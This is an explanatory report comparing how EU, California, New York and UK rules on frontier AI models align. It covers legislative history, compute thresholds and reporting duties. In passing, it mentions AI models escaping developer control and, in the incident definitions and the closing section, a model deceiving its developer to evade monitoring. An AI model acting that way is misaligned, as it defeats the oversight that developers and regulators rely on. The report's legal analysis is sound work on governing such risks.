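# Frontier AI Obligations in the EU, California, New York and the UK: How Far They Align

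## The four regimes and what compatibility means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer expert questions in many fields and work through long tasks with little supervision. A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, trains them. Governments worry most about a few severe outcomes, such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control.

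Companies first managed these risks through their own written policies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. It also observed that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. The European Union, California and New York are three of those jurisdictions. Illinois has since passed a law too, SB 315, which largely repeats California's and adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. The United Kingdom, which hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, still relies on promises and testing. The same developers face all of these demands, so they need to know how much of their work for one regime will also satisfy the others.

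### Four regimes, four kinds of legal force

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies in every member state without needing national legislation. It places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of models with systemic risk, a status it presumes once training exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, which reproduces the text, lists the four additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level; track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not set a reporting deadline in days.

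The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and it was published on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter covers only the few developers whose models carry systemic risk, and it is the chapter to compare with the American laws.

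Signing the Code is optional. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, notes in its overview of the frontier laws that Meta declined to sign.

A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show by other adequate means that it does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. For signatories, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

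Article 55 allows providers to "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a formal technical standard written at the Commission's request. Only compliance with that standard gives providers a legal presumption of conformity. Signatories to a code can also withdraw at any time.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2027, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* (2025). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted that July, postponed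 the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out, leaves the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

California's law is an ordinary statute with no companion code. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the statute's duties in full. They apply to anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, meaning one above 10^26 FLOP, but the weightier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute prescribes very few safety measures. It requires large developers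 to write, publish and comply with a safety policy, so the state enforces each company's own commitments. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES).

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating a "chapter amendment", a follow-up bill that changes a law just after its signature, and she signed that amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the entire text with a new one that uses California's thresholds and much of California's wording, so commentary from 2025 describes the earlier text.

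The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, administers it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that DIGIT had opened registration for large developers, who must register by the day the law takes effect, and that the Attorney General had set up a unit to enforce the law.

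The United Kingdom has no comparable statute. It relies on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, counts 20 signatories to the commitments and places them among the lightest of the nine. A developer that broke the commitments would face embarrassment, but no regulator could penalize it under them.

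| Regime | Legal force | Start date | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code | Binding regulation; the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| California: SB 53 | State statute | 1 January 2026 | OES receives reports; Attorney General enforces |
| New York: RAISE Act | State statute, rewritten March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | DIGIT administers; Attorney General enforces |
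| United Kingdom | Voluntary pledges and testing by agreement | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | None; AISI tests models |

### The framework, the model report and the incident report

The three binding regimes differ in legal force but require much the same paperwork from developers. That paperwork starts with a published safety policy, which the Seoul commitments also call for.

A **safety framework** is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. It sets out which capabilities the developer would treat as dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. It is called a "frontier AI framework" in the state laws and a "Safety and Security Framework" in the Code. In both cases, the policy covers the developer's frontier models generally and exists before any one of them is ready for release.

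In a **model report**, the developer applies that policy to a single model. California and New York require a public "transparency report" when a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Under the Code, the developer sends a "Model Report" to the AI Office before the model reaches the EU market, and must explain in the report why the remaining risks are acceptable.

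An **incident report** tells an authority that something has gone wrong. State law requires one for a "critical safety incident", such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The EU's term, "serious incident", is broader. Every regime with this duty sets a deadline or at least requires prompt reporting.

### Three tests of compatibility

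Regimes that require similar paperwork may still not be compatible. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. METR mentions this difference but finds the two laws so alike that it does not discuss New York's separately. Wiley Rein lists the same deadline as a marked departure from California and concludes that New York has created "another unique state standard". Both readings are defensible because they address different questions. "Compatible" can mean at least three things, and it helps to test each separately.

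The regimes are **consistent** if none demands something that another forbids. The incident deadlines don't conflict, because a developer that reports within 72 hours of first having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred will also meet California's 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery. The requirements for safety frameworks are also consistent. California asks a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, from risk thresholds to the internal use of its models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the ten topics but asks the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework detailed enough for New York should be detailed enough for California.

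Two laws can pass the test and still be awkward to comply with together. California and New York can both penalise a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. If a company publishes a single framework for both states, California can also enforce every detail added to satisfy New York. This gives lawyers a reason to write cautiously where New York calls for detail, but it does not make the two laws contradictory.

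**Reuse** means that one document or action satisfies all the regimes. Whether this is possible depends on the document. The transparency reports required by California and New York contain the same seven basic items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and the same four summaries from large developers. Both laws also accept the information as part of a larger document, and both name the "system card" or "model card" that companies usually publish with a new model, so one web page can satisfy both states. That page will not satisfy the EU if the developer has signed the Code, because the AI Office expects a separate submission that also describes the model's architecture and justifies accepting its risks, which neither state asks for.

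Filings to an authority are harder to reuse across regimes than publications. A developer can send the same account of an incident to OES and to DIGIT, but it has to send it twice. Even near-identical clauses may work differently in practice. Both states require a large developer to send a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, and both allow another reasonable schedule. In California the developer sets that schedule and informs OES in writing, while in New York it has to request the schedule and get DIGIT's agreement. A developer that moved to half-yearly summaries in California might well still have to write quarterly ones for New York. It is therefore useful to consider reuse of the analysis, the text and the filing separately, because a developer can often reuse the analysis but not the filing.

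**Recognition**, where one regime legally accepts compliance with another, is the most demanding test of compatibility, and the statutes provide only a narrow example. SB 53 allows OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats it as complying with the state's reporting duty to the extent that it does so. If it falls short of the federal rule, it violates state law. New York's version works the same way, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the report to the federal authorities.

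The clause covers incident reports, and only federal rules can qualify, not the EU's or the other state's. Both statutes also make their duties "cumulative" with those under any other law, so complying with another law does not relieve a developer of any duty unless the statute itself provides for it. In the EU, a developer outside the Code could presumably submit its Californian framework to the Commission as part of its "alternative adequate means". The Commission would have to assess the framework as evidence of compliance with Article 55, but the framework's compliance with Californian law would carry no legal weight in itself.

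The tests apply only loosely to the United Kingdom. A voluntary pledge can hardly conflict with a statute in law, and the UK imposes no duty that another regime's paperwork could satisfy. One can still ask whether the documents a developer writes for the EU, California and New York also deliver what it promised in Seoul.

Reuse is also less reliable than recognition over several years. A shared system card works in both states because their lists of required contents happen to match, but either state could change its list. New York has already given DIGIT the power to make rules, including rules that add reporting or publication requirements. If DIGIT uses that power, a document that met both laws on 1 January 2027 could fall short in New York a year later. Under a recognition clause, a developer could keep following a single rule for as long as the designation stood.

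## How the drafters reused each other's texts

California and New York require the same items in a transparency report because New York's drafters worked from California's statute. There is no sign that drafters in either state worked from the EU's Code. This partly explains why a developer can publish one document for both states but must write another for the EU.

The evidence for borrowing is stronger for some pairs of texts than for others. The strongest evidence is a drafter's own statement. Long runs of near-identical wording are almost as strong, because two legislatures would not write the same forty words by chance. A shared source is much weaker evidence, since drafters who have read the same company policies may write similar rules without having read each other's texts.

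### Company policies, Seoul and the Code

The oldest of these texts are company policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies named in advance the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions they would then take. In Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to write and publish similar policies. The Code, published in July 2025, requires a Safety and Security Framework with the same basic structure, but a regulator now reads the result.

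The AI Act also gave the Code's drafters a reason to look at this material. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages codes of practice, and lets it invite model providers to take part in the drafting. Companies with their own policies could therefore argue for their methods before deciding whether to sign. The order of events, the shared structure and the companies' access to the process are good circumstantial evidence that the Code derives from the policies, though they don't show that anyone copied a clause.

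For California the evidence is better, because the drafter said where the idea came from.

### SB 1047, its veto and the California Report

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 and covered models trained with 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down before they began training it. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen these requirements, and fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing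 used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that safety protocols "must be adopted", but objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to provide that analysis. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group.

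The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no bill, but argued for a "trust, but verify" approach in which companies disclose how they manage risk and outsiders have some way to check. It cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden its own research on smoking and cancer, as a cautionary example. Its recommendations included public disclosure of safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation.

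Wiener had by then introduced SB 53, but MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the February version as largely a whistleblower bill. On 9 July, three weeks after the report, he announced a rewrite. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said that the new provisions drew on the working group's recommendations and "codify voluntary agreements made by leading AI developers". The release linked those agreements to the text of the Seoul commitments. Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the same two sources.

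The opening findings of California's enacted statute, which AGORA reproduces, credit the working group and its report and state that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that its requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. The evidence linking company policy to Californian law therefore comes from the bill's author, a sponsor, the legislature and one of the companies concerned. Only the link between California and New York has evidence this good.

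SB 53 also clearly draws on SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, and the committee's staff treated SB 1047 as the predecessor of SB 53. The July rewrite of SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the plan for a public computing cluster and the name of the main document, the "safety and security protocol". It left out the duties before training, the compulsory shutdown capability, the ban on unsafe releases and the state board.

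SB 53 departs from the California Report in places, however. The report cautioned against using company size to decide who is covered, since small firms can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The legislature adopted a revenue threshold anyway. Business groups seeking further changes, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted this warning to the committee. The report also stressed independent evaluation. In July the committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature later removed it.

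### The September concessions

That removal was one of many changes in the last weeks, which matter beyond California because New York later copied the result. The committee's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill before most of these changes. That version required a developer to describe its safety protocol "in specific detail". It counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, as a critical safety incident. It applied to anyone who had trained a model above the computing threshold, regardless of revenue, but the committee's own amendments proposed a revenue floor of $100 million.

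By September the protocol had become a "frontier AI framework", in which a developer describes how it "approaches" a list of topics. Access to weights counted as an incident only if it led to death or injury. The revenue floor for the heavier duties was $500 million, and the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. According to the committee's September analysis, this narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns". The definition of a catastrophe, however, became broader, with the threshold falling from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

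### No direct link from the Code to California

None of the sixteen findings in SB 53 mentions the Code, the AI Act or the European Union, and neither does Wiener's July announcement. The timing makes direct copying even less likely, since the July text is dated 8 July and Wiener announced it on 9 July, a day before the final Code came out. Earlier drafts of the Code had been public for months, so his staff could have read them, but nobody involved has said they were a source. The September changes came after the final Code, and the committee attributed them to domestic opponents.

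SB 53 has a weaker connection to the AI Act itself. Staff wrote in September that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". The remark comes in a discussion of which models the bill should cover, right after a long quotation from the California Report. In that passage, the working group pointed to the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but was more interested in the regulator's freedom to consider other criteria, such as a model's capabilities or its number of users. SB 53 adopted neither, since its threshold is ten times higher and its Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

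The link between the Code and SB 53 is indirect. Both draw on the companies' own policies and the Seoul commitments, and the California Report passed some of the AI Act's ideas about thresholds on to California lawmakers. A developer will recognise the same ideas in both texts, but it can't assume that similar terms cover the same things, because neither text's drafters worked from the other's definitions.

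### The New York bill of June 2025

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as inspired, like SB 53, by California's vetoed SB 1047. On several points, the RAISE Act stayed closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 did. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart made for the same think tank, Gluck traces two provisions to SB 1047 that are absent from SB 53: the ban on releasing dangerous models, and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports that starts once the developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

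The legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025, five days before the final California Report was published, so the final version can't have shaped the bill. The sponsors' later press release urging the governor to sign, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), quoted the report's warning that the opportunity for effective AI governance "may not remain open indefinitely".

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to write and publish a safety and security protocol before releasing a frontier model, and to put "appropriate safeguards" in place. The developer could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to show the Attorney General the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law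 required. Fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The sponsors removed an annual outside audit and a section protecting whistleblowers from earlier drafts of this bill before the vote, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Bores's office thought that state labour law already protected most of the whistleblowers concerned. Commentators often still attribute both provisions to the bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) counts them among those that the later amendment removed, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the audit as a duty. The governor's intervention took away neither protection, which matters in judging how much it weakened the bill.

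### Hochul's counter-proposal and the compromise

Hochul had until the end of the year to act. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, which gave her an alternative text. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the fullest account of the negotiation, reports that she opened with a proposal "nearly verbatim to California SB 53", which would have replaced the whole bill. MultiState adds that she had reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature refused. For a while, the governor treated her proposal as a best offer, and the sponsors would not concede that much.

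Governor Hochul and New York's legislators eventually agreed to use California's text as the base and negotiate departures from it. The legislators' main success was restoring the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Hochul's proposal had replaced with California's 15 days. They also changed the verb in the framework clause, added a requirement for detail, and secured a new state office to administer the law.

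Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval memo, in which she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She announced an agreement on "certain clarifications", which in fact replaced the whole bill. They included published frameworks with standardised criteria, the 72-hour deadline and the new office.

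Legislators introduced the amending bill in the Assembly as A9449 on 6 January 2026 and two days later in the Senate as S8828, where Gounardes sponsored it. It passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, ninety days after she signed that version. So the stricter law seems to have been formally in force in New York for about a week.

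### Four clauses side by side

| Clause | New York bill, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | New York law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Critical harm": at least 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or damage of $1 billion or more | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, from "a single incident" | Same wording as SB 53 |
| Safety framework | A "safety and security protocol" with "reasonable protections", test procedures "in detail" and a responsible senior employee | A "frontier AI framework" on how the developer "approaches" ten topics | The same ten topics, but "in detail" and with "handles" for "approaches" |
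| Incident | "Safety incident": includes theft of weights or a critical failure of controls, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | "Critical safety incident": four kinds; theft of weights counts only after "death or bodily injury" | The same four kinds |
| Large developer | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue, with affiliates | Same test as SB 53 |

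The last two columns would prove copying even if the press had not reported it. In the list of ten framework topics, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* differs from SB 53 only in its cross-references and a missing hyphen. Several legislative findings also match. Both legislatures find that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" their frameworks as a best practice, and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

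One cross-reference in New York's statute seems to be left over from the old numbering. California exempts summaries of internal risk assessments from public-records requests when developers send them "pursuant to" section 22757.12, which creates the duty to send them. New York has the same exemption and cites its equivalent section, 1421, but its drafters had moved the duty to section 1422. A lawyer could still make sense of the reference, since section 1421 requires a framework that covers internal use.

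New York's legislators also copied the concessions that California had made to opponents of SB 53. The amendment excludes risks from information that is already public, lawful activity of the federal government and losses in share value, all of which were late changes to SB 53. New York took its narrower definition of an incident from the same concessions. The June bill would have required a developer to report the theft of its model's weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, but under the amended law a theft is not in itself an incident unless somebody is hurt.

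### What New York kept and what it gave up

Set against SB 53, the final law contains these departures, some kept from the June bill and others new:

- the shorter deadline for incident reports;
- the stronger wording of the framework clause;
- an office with the power to make rules, which large developers pay for in proportionate shares;
- a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, in which a large developer names its owners and contacts;
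- a higher maximum fine for repeat violations, $3 million against California's flat $1 million;
- an exemption for academic research, and an express limit to models with some connection to New York.

Set against the June bill, the legislature gave up:

- the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- the separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- the use of computing costs to decide who is covered;
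- the coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one;
- the requirement to record tests so that others could repeat them;
- the Attorney General's access to a nearly unredacted protocol;
- nine-tenths of the maximum fines.

New York also left out one substantial part of SB 53, its protections for employees who report catastrophic risks or violations. The June bill had none either, so the omission did not result from the negotiation.

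The most important loss is the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the June bill, the state could have sued a developer for releasing such a model even if the developer had met every paperwork requirement. Under the amended law, it can sue only when a developer fails to publish or report, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. The change to the size test probably matters less for now. Route Fifty points out that a well-funded start-up with little revenue could fall outside the new test, as could some Chinese developers, but MultiState judged that both versions covered the most advanced companies.

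### Did alignment weaken the law?

Critics of the deal believe the industry used alignment to get a weaker law. According to Route Fifty, SB 53 had itself been changed significantly "at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers". By adopting its text, Hochul brought the results of that lobbying into a state whose legislature had voted for stricter rules. Berman and Oberfield, two New York lawyers, wrote that technology companies had pressed their views aggressively and that the outcome did not go substantively further than California's law. Bores accused some in the industry of presenting SB 53 as "the ceiling on AI safety".

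Supporters of a common text can answer that it got a law enacted. If the veto threat was real, New York would have had no law without the compromise. Companies that had already built their processes around SB 53 also had less to object to in a near-copy. By the time the New York law takes effect, developers will have had a year of practice under California's, and Cooley concludes that a single compliance programme for both states is feasible.

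Hochul's complaint about specificity also has some merit. The June bill relied heavily on words like "reasonable" and "appropriate". Gluck compared the two texts before the deal and found that SB 53 was more prescriptive about what a framework must contain, and that the New York bill left firms less certain how to comply.

Saving developers work explains only part of what happened, however. Shared definitions, one list of framework topics and one form of transparency report do save work, but New York could have adopted all of them and kept its release ban, which would not have required a second set of documents. Nor is a law harder to comply with when the fine is $10 million rather than $1 million. The lower fines and the missing ban therefore need a different defence, either that the original provisions were bad policy or that Hochul would not have signed the bill without the changes. The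 second is plausible, but Hochul set that condition herself.

Gounardes, one of the sponsors, called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores, the other, said it had shown SB 53 to be "merely a first step". Compared with the other state laws enacted by then, Gounardes's claim is fair on deadlines, oversight and repeat fines, but not on whistleblowers.

### The "Sacramento effect" and Illinois

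Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The new frontier*, call New York's amendment "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". The phrase adapts "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to companies and countries outside the Union. Less than twelve weeks passed between Newsom's signature and Hochul's. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states.

The comparison with the Brussels effect is a little loose. EU rules often spread because companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere, whether or not other governments change their laws. In New York, the governor took California's statute and proposed it to the legislature. Companies' preference for a single standard may well have helped, but through lobbying, and only after the legislature had passed a different bill. Once the bill's sponsors had some bargaining power, New York also stopped short of copying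 California's statute in full.

Illinois also copied the template in 2026. Its SB 315 adds an outside audit, which California's legislature had considered and dropped. Three states now use one text, so the "Sacramento effect" is a fair description of what has happened to American frontier AI law, though it doesn't apply to the EU.

New York's legislators copied California's definitions into their own statute without referring to SB 53, so amending SB 53 will not change New York's law. The two texts could soon begin to diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. New York's office must also report each year and may suggest changes to the law, but its first report is not due until 2028.

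## Which developers, models and harms each regime covers

In all three binding regimes, coverage depends first on the amount of computation used to train a model, but the EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and New York's. The regimes also differ in which harms a developer must look for and in how they treat models not yet available outside the company.

### Thresholds for models and companies

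The EU applies two compute thresholds under the AI Act. Under guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models have basic duties on documentation and copyright. Above 10^25 FLOP, Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider then also has duties on systemic risk.

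The Commission can depart from this presumption in either direction. A provider must notify it within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will pass it. PPC Land, a trade news site, notes that the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. The provider may also argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act's criteria for doing so include benchmark results, the size of the model and its training data, and the number of users. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, notes that the comparison with "the most advanced models" leaves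 the Commission wide discretion, because that standard changes as models improve.

California and New York set fixed thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a start-up that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large developer in January 2027. The test also includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A small laboratory owned by a large technology company therefore counts as a large developer, but one in which that company holds only a minority stake normally does not.

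No official in either state can add a dangerous model below the threshold or exempt a harmless one above it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but according to the California State Assembly's staff analysis, lawmakers replaced this power with recommendations to the legislature. New York's DIGIT can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the statute sets both numbers.

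| | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No test | More than $500 million in revenue for the main duties |
| Power over individual models | Commission can add or exempt them | None |
| Power to change the threshold | Commission, by delegated act | Legislature only |

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also produce a safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and reports on internal use. The EU has no equivalent middle group. A start-up with no revenue has the same statutory duties as Google if its model passes 10^25 FLOP and the Commission grants no exception.

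California and New York do not regulate every model made by a company that meets their company test. The company's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. A transparency report is due only when the company releases a frontier model, and the company must report only incidents involving those models. California also encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller foundation models, but New York's law does not.

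SB 53's whistleblower chapter also covers smaller models. In AGORA's copy of the text, the chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, not just frontier models. An employee who handles safety risks at a frontier developer is therefore protected from retaliation for warning the Attorney General about a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, even though the rest of the statute imposes no obligations on the company for that model.

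### What counts as training

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text using a very large collection of writing. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set of material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts it to make approaches that succeed more likely.

Both state laws count the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ...". The EU counts cumulative compute, which under recital 111 of the Act includes compute used for activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model).

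If a developer uses a very large model to generate training data for a smaller one, the EU counts the computation used to generate that data toward the smaller model's total. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, so under California's law the developer could argue that this computation was not part of the smaller model's training.

The laws also differ in how they treat companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission presumes that a company has become the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In California and New York, a frontier developer is one that has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power. A small firm that lightly fine-tunes a downloadable frontier model therefore should not become a frontier developer, though the compute from the original training run counts when determining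 whether the model is a frontier model.

The European Commission's guidelines include an annex with two ways of estimating compute. One starts from the hardware and how long it ran, the other from the model's architecture. The usual short form of the second method is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often words or parts of words. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to change the parameters. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only these "active" parameters.

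Take a model with 150 billion active parameters (1.5 × 10^11) and 40 trillion training tokens (4 × 10^13):

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. In the EU, its provider must notify the Commission and, unless it wins an exception, assess the model's systemic risks. The two states require nothing for this model, whatever the company's revenue.

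Later training could bring the model up to the state threshold, but it would have to add 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 1.8 times the compute used for its entire pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than this. Reinforcement learning might use enough, but the result can depend on whether the developer counts the compute used to generate the model's attempts, at about two operations per parameter for each token, as well as the compute used to train on them, at about six.

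| Further training | Compute added | New total | Frontier model in the states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens | 9 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Continued pretraining on 20 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Reinforcement learning on 60 trillion tokens, without the cost of generating them | 5.4 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, with the cost of generating them | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |

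The last two rows describe the same training. The phrase "computing for … reinforcement learning" more naturally includes the attempts, because reinforcement learning requires them, but neither statute says whether they count. DIGIT could clarify this for New York in a rule.

### Frontier models below the state threshold

Some of the most advanced models fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California's legislature expected to cover them, according to Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, the company's chief science officer shared its pretraining loss curve, which tracks how well successive models predict text, and stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with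 the same figure. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes him as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and links to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the compute figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

Anthropic had already said in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some later models evidently improved a lot without crossing that threshold.

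The disclosure does not exempt Anthropic from the state laws, because one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" allows for several such models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it. If he is right, California requires a transparency report for Fable but not for those Opus models. Anthropic also would not have to report it if one of those Opus models deceived the company to get around its monitoring. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but doing so is voluntary for models below the threshold.

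The EU covers the same models if they were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The difference between the EU and California thresholds therefore now affects current models, and the AI Office may be entitled to safety information about a Californian company's model that California cannot require.

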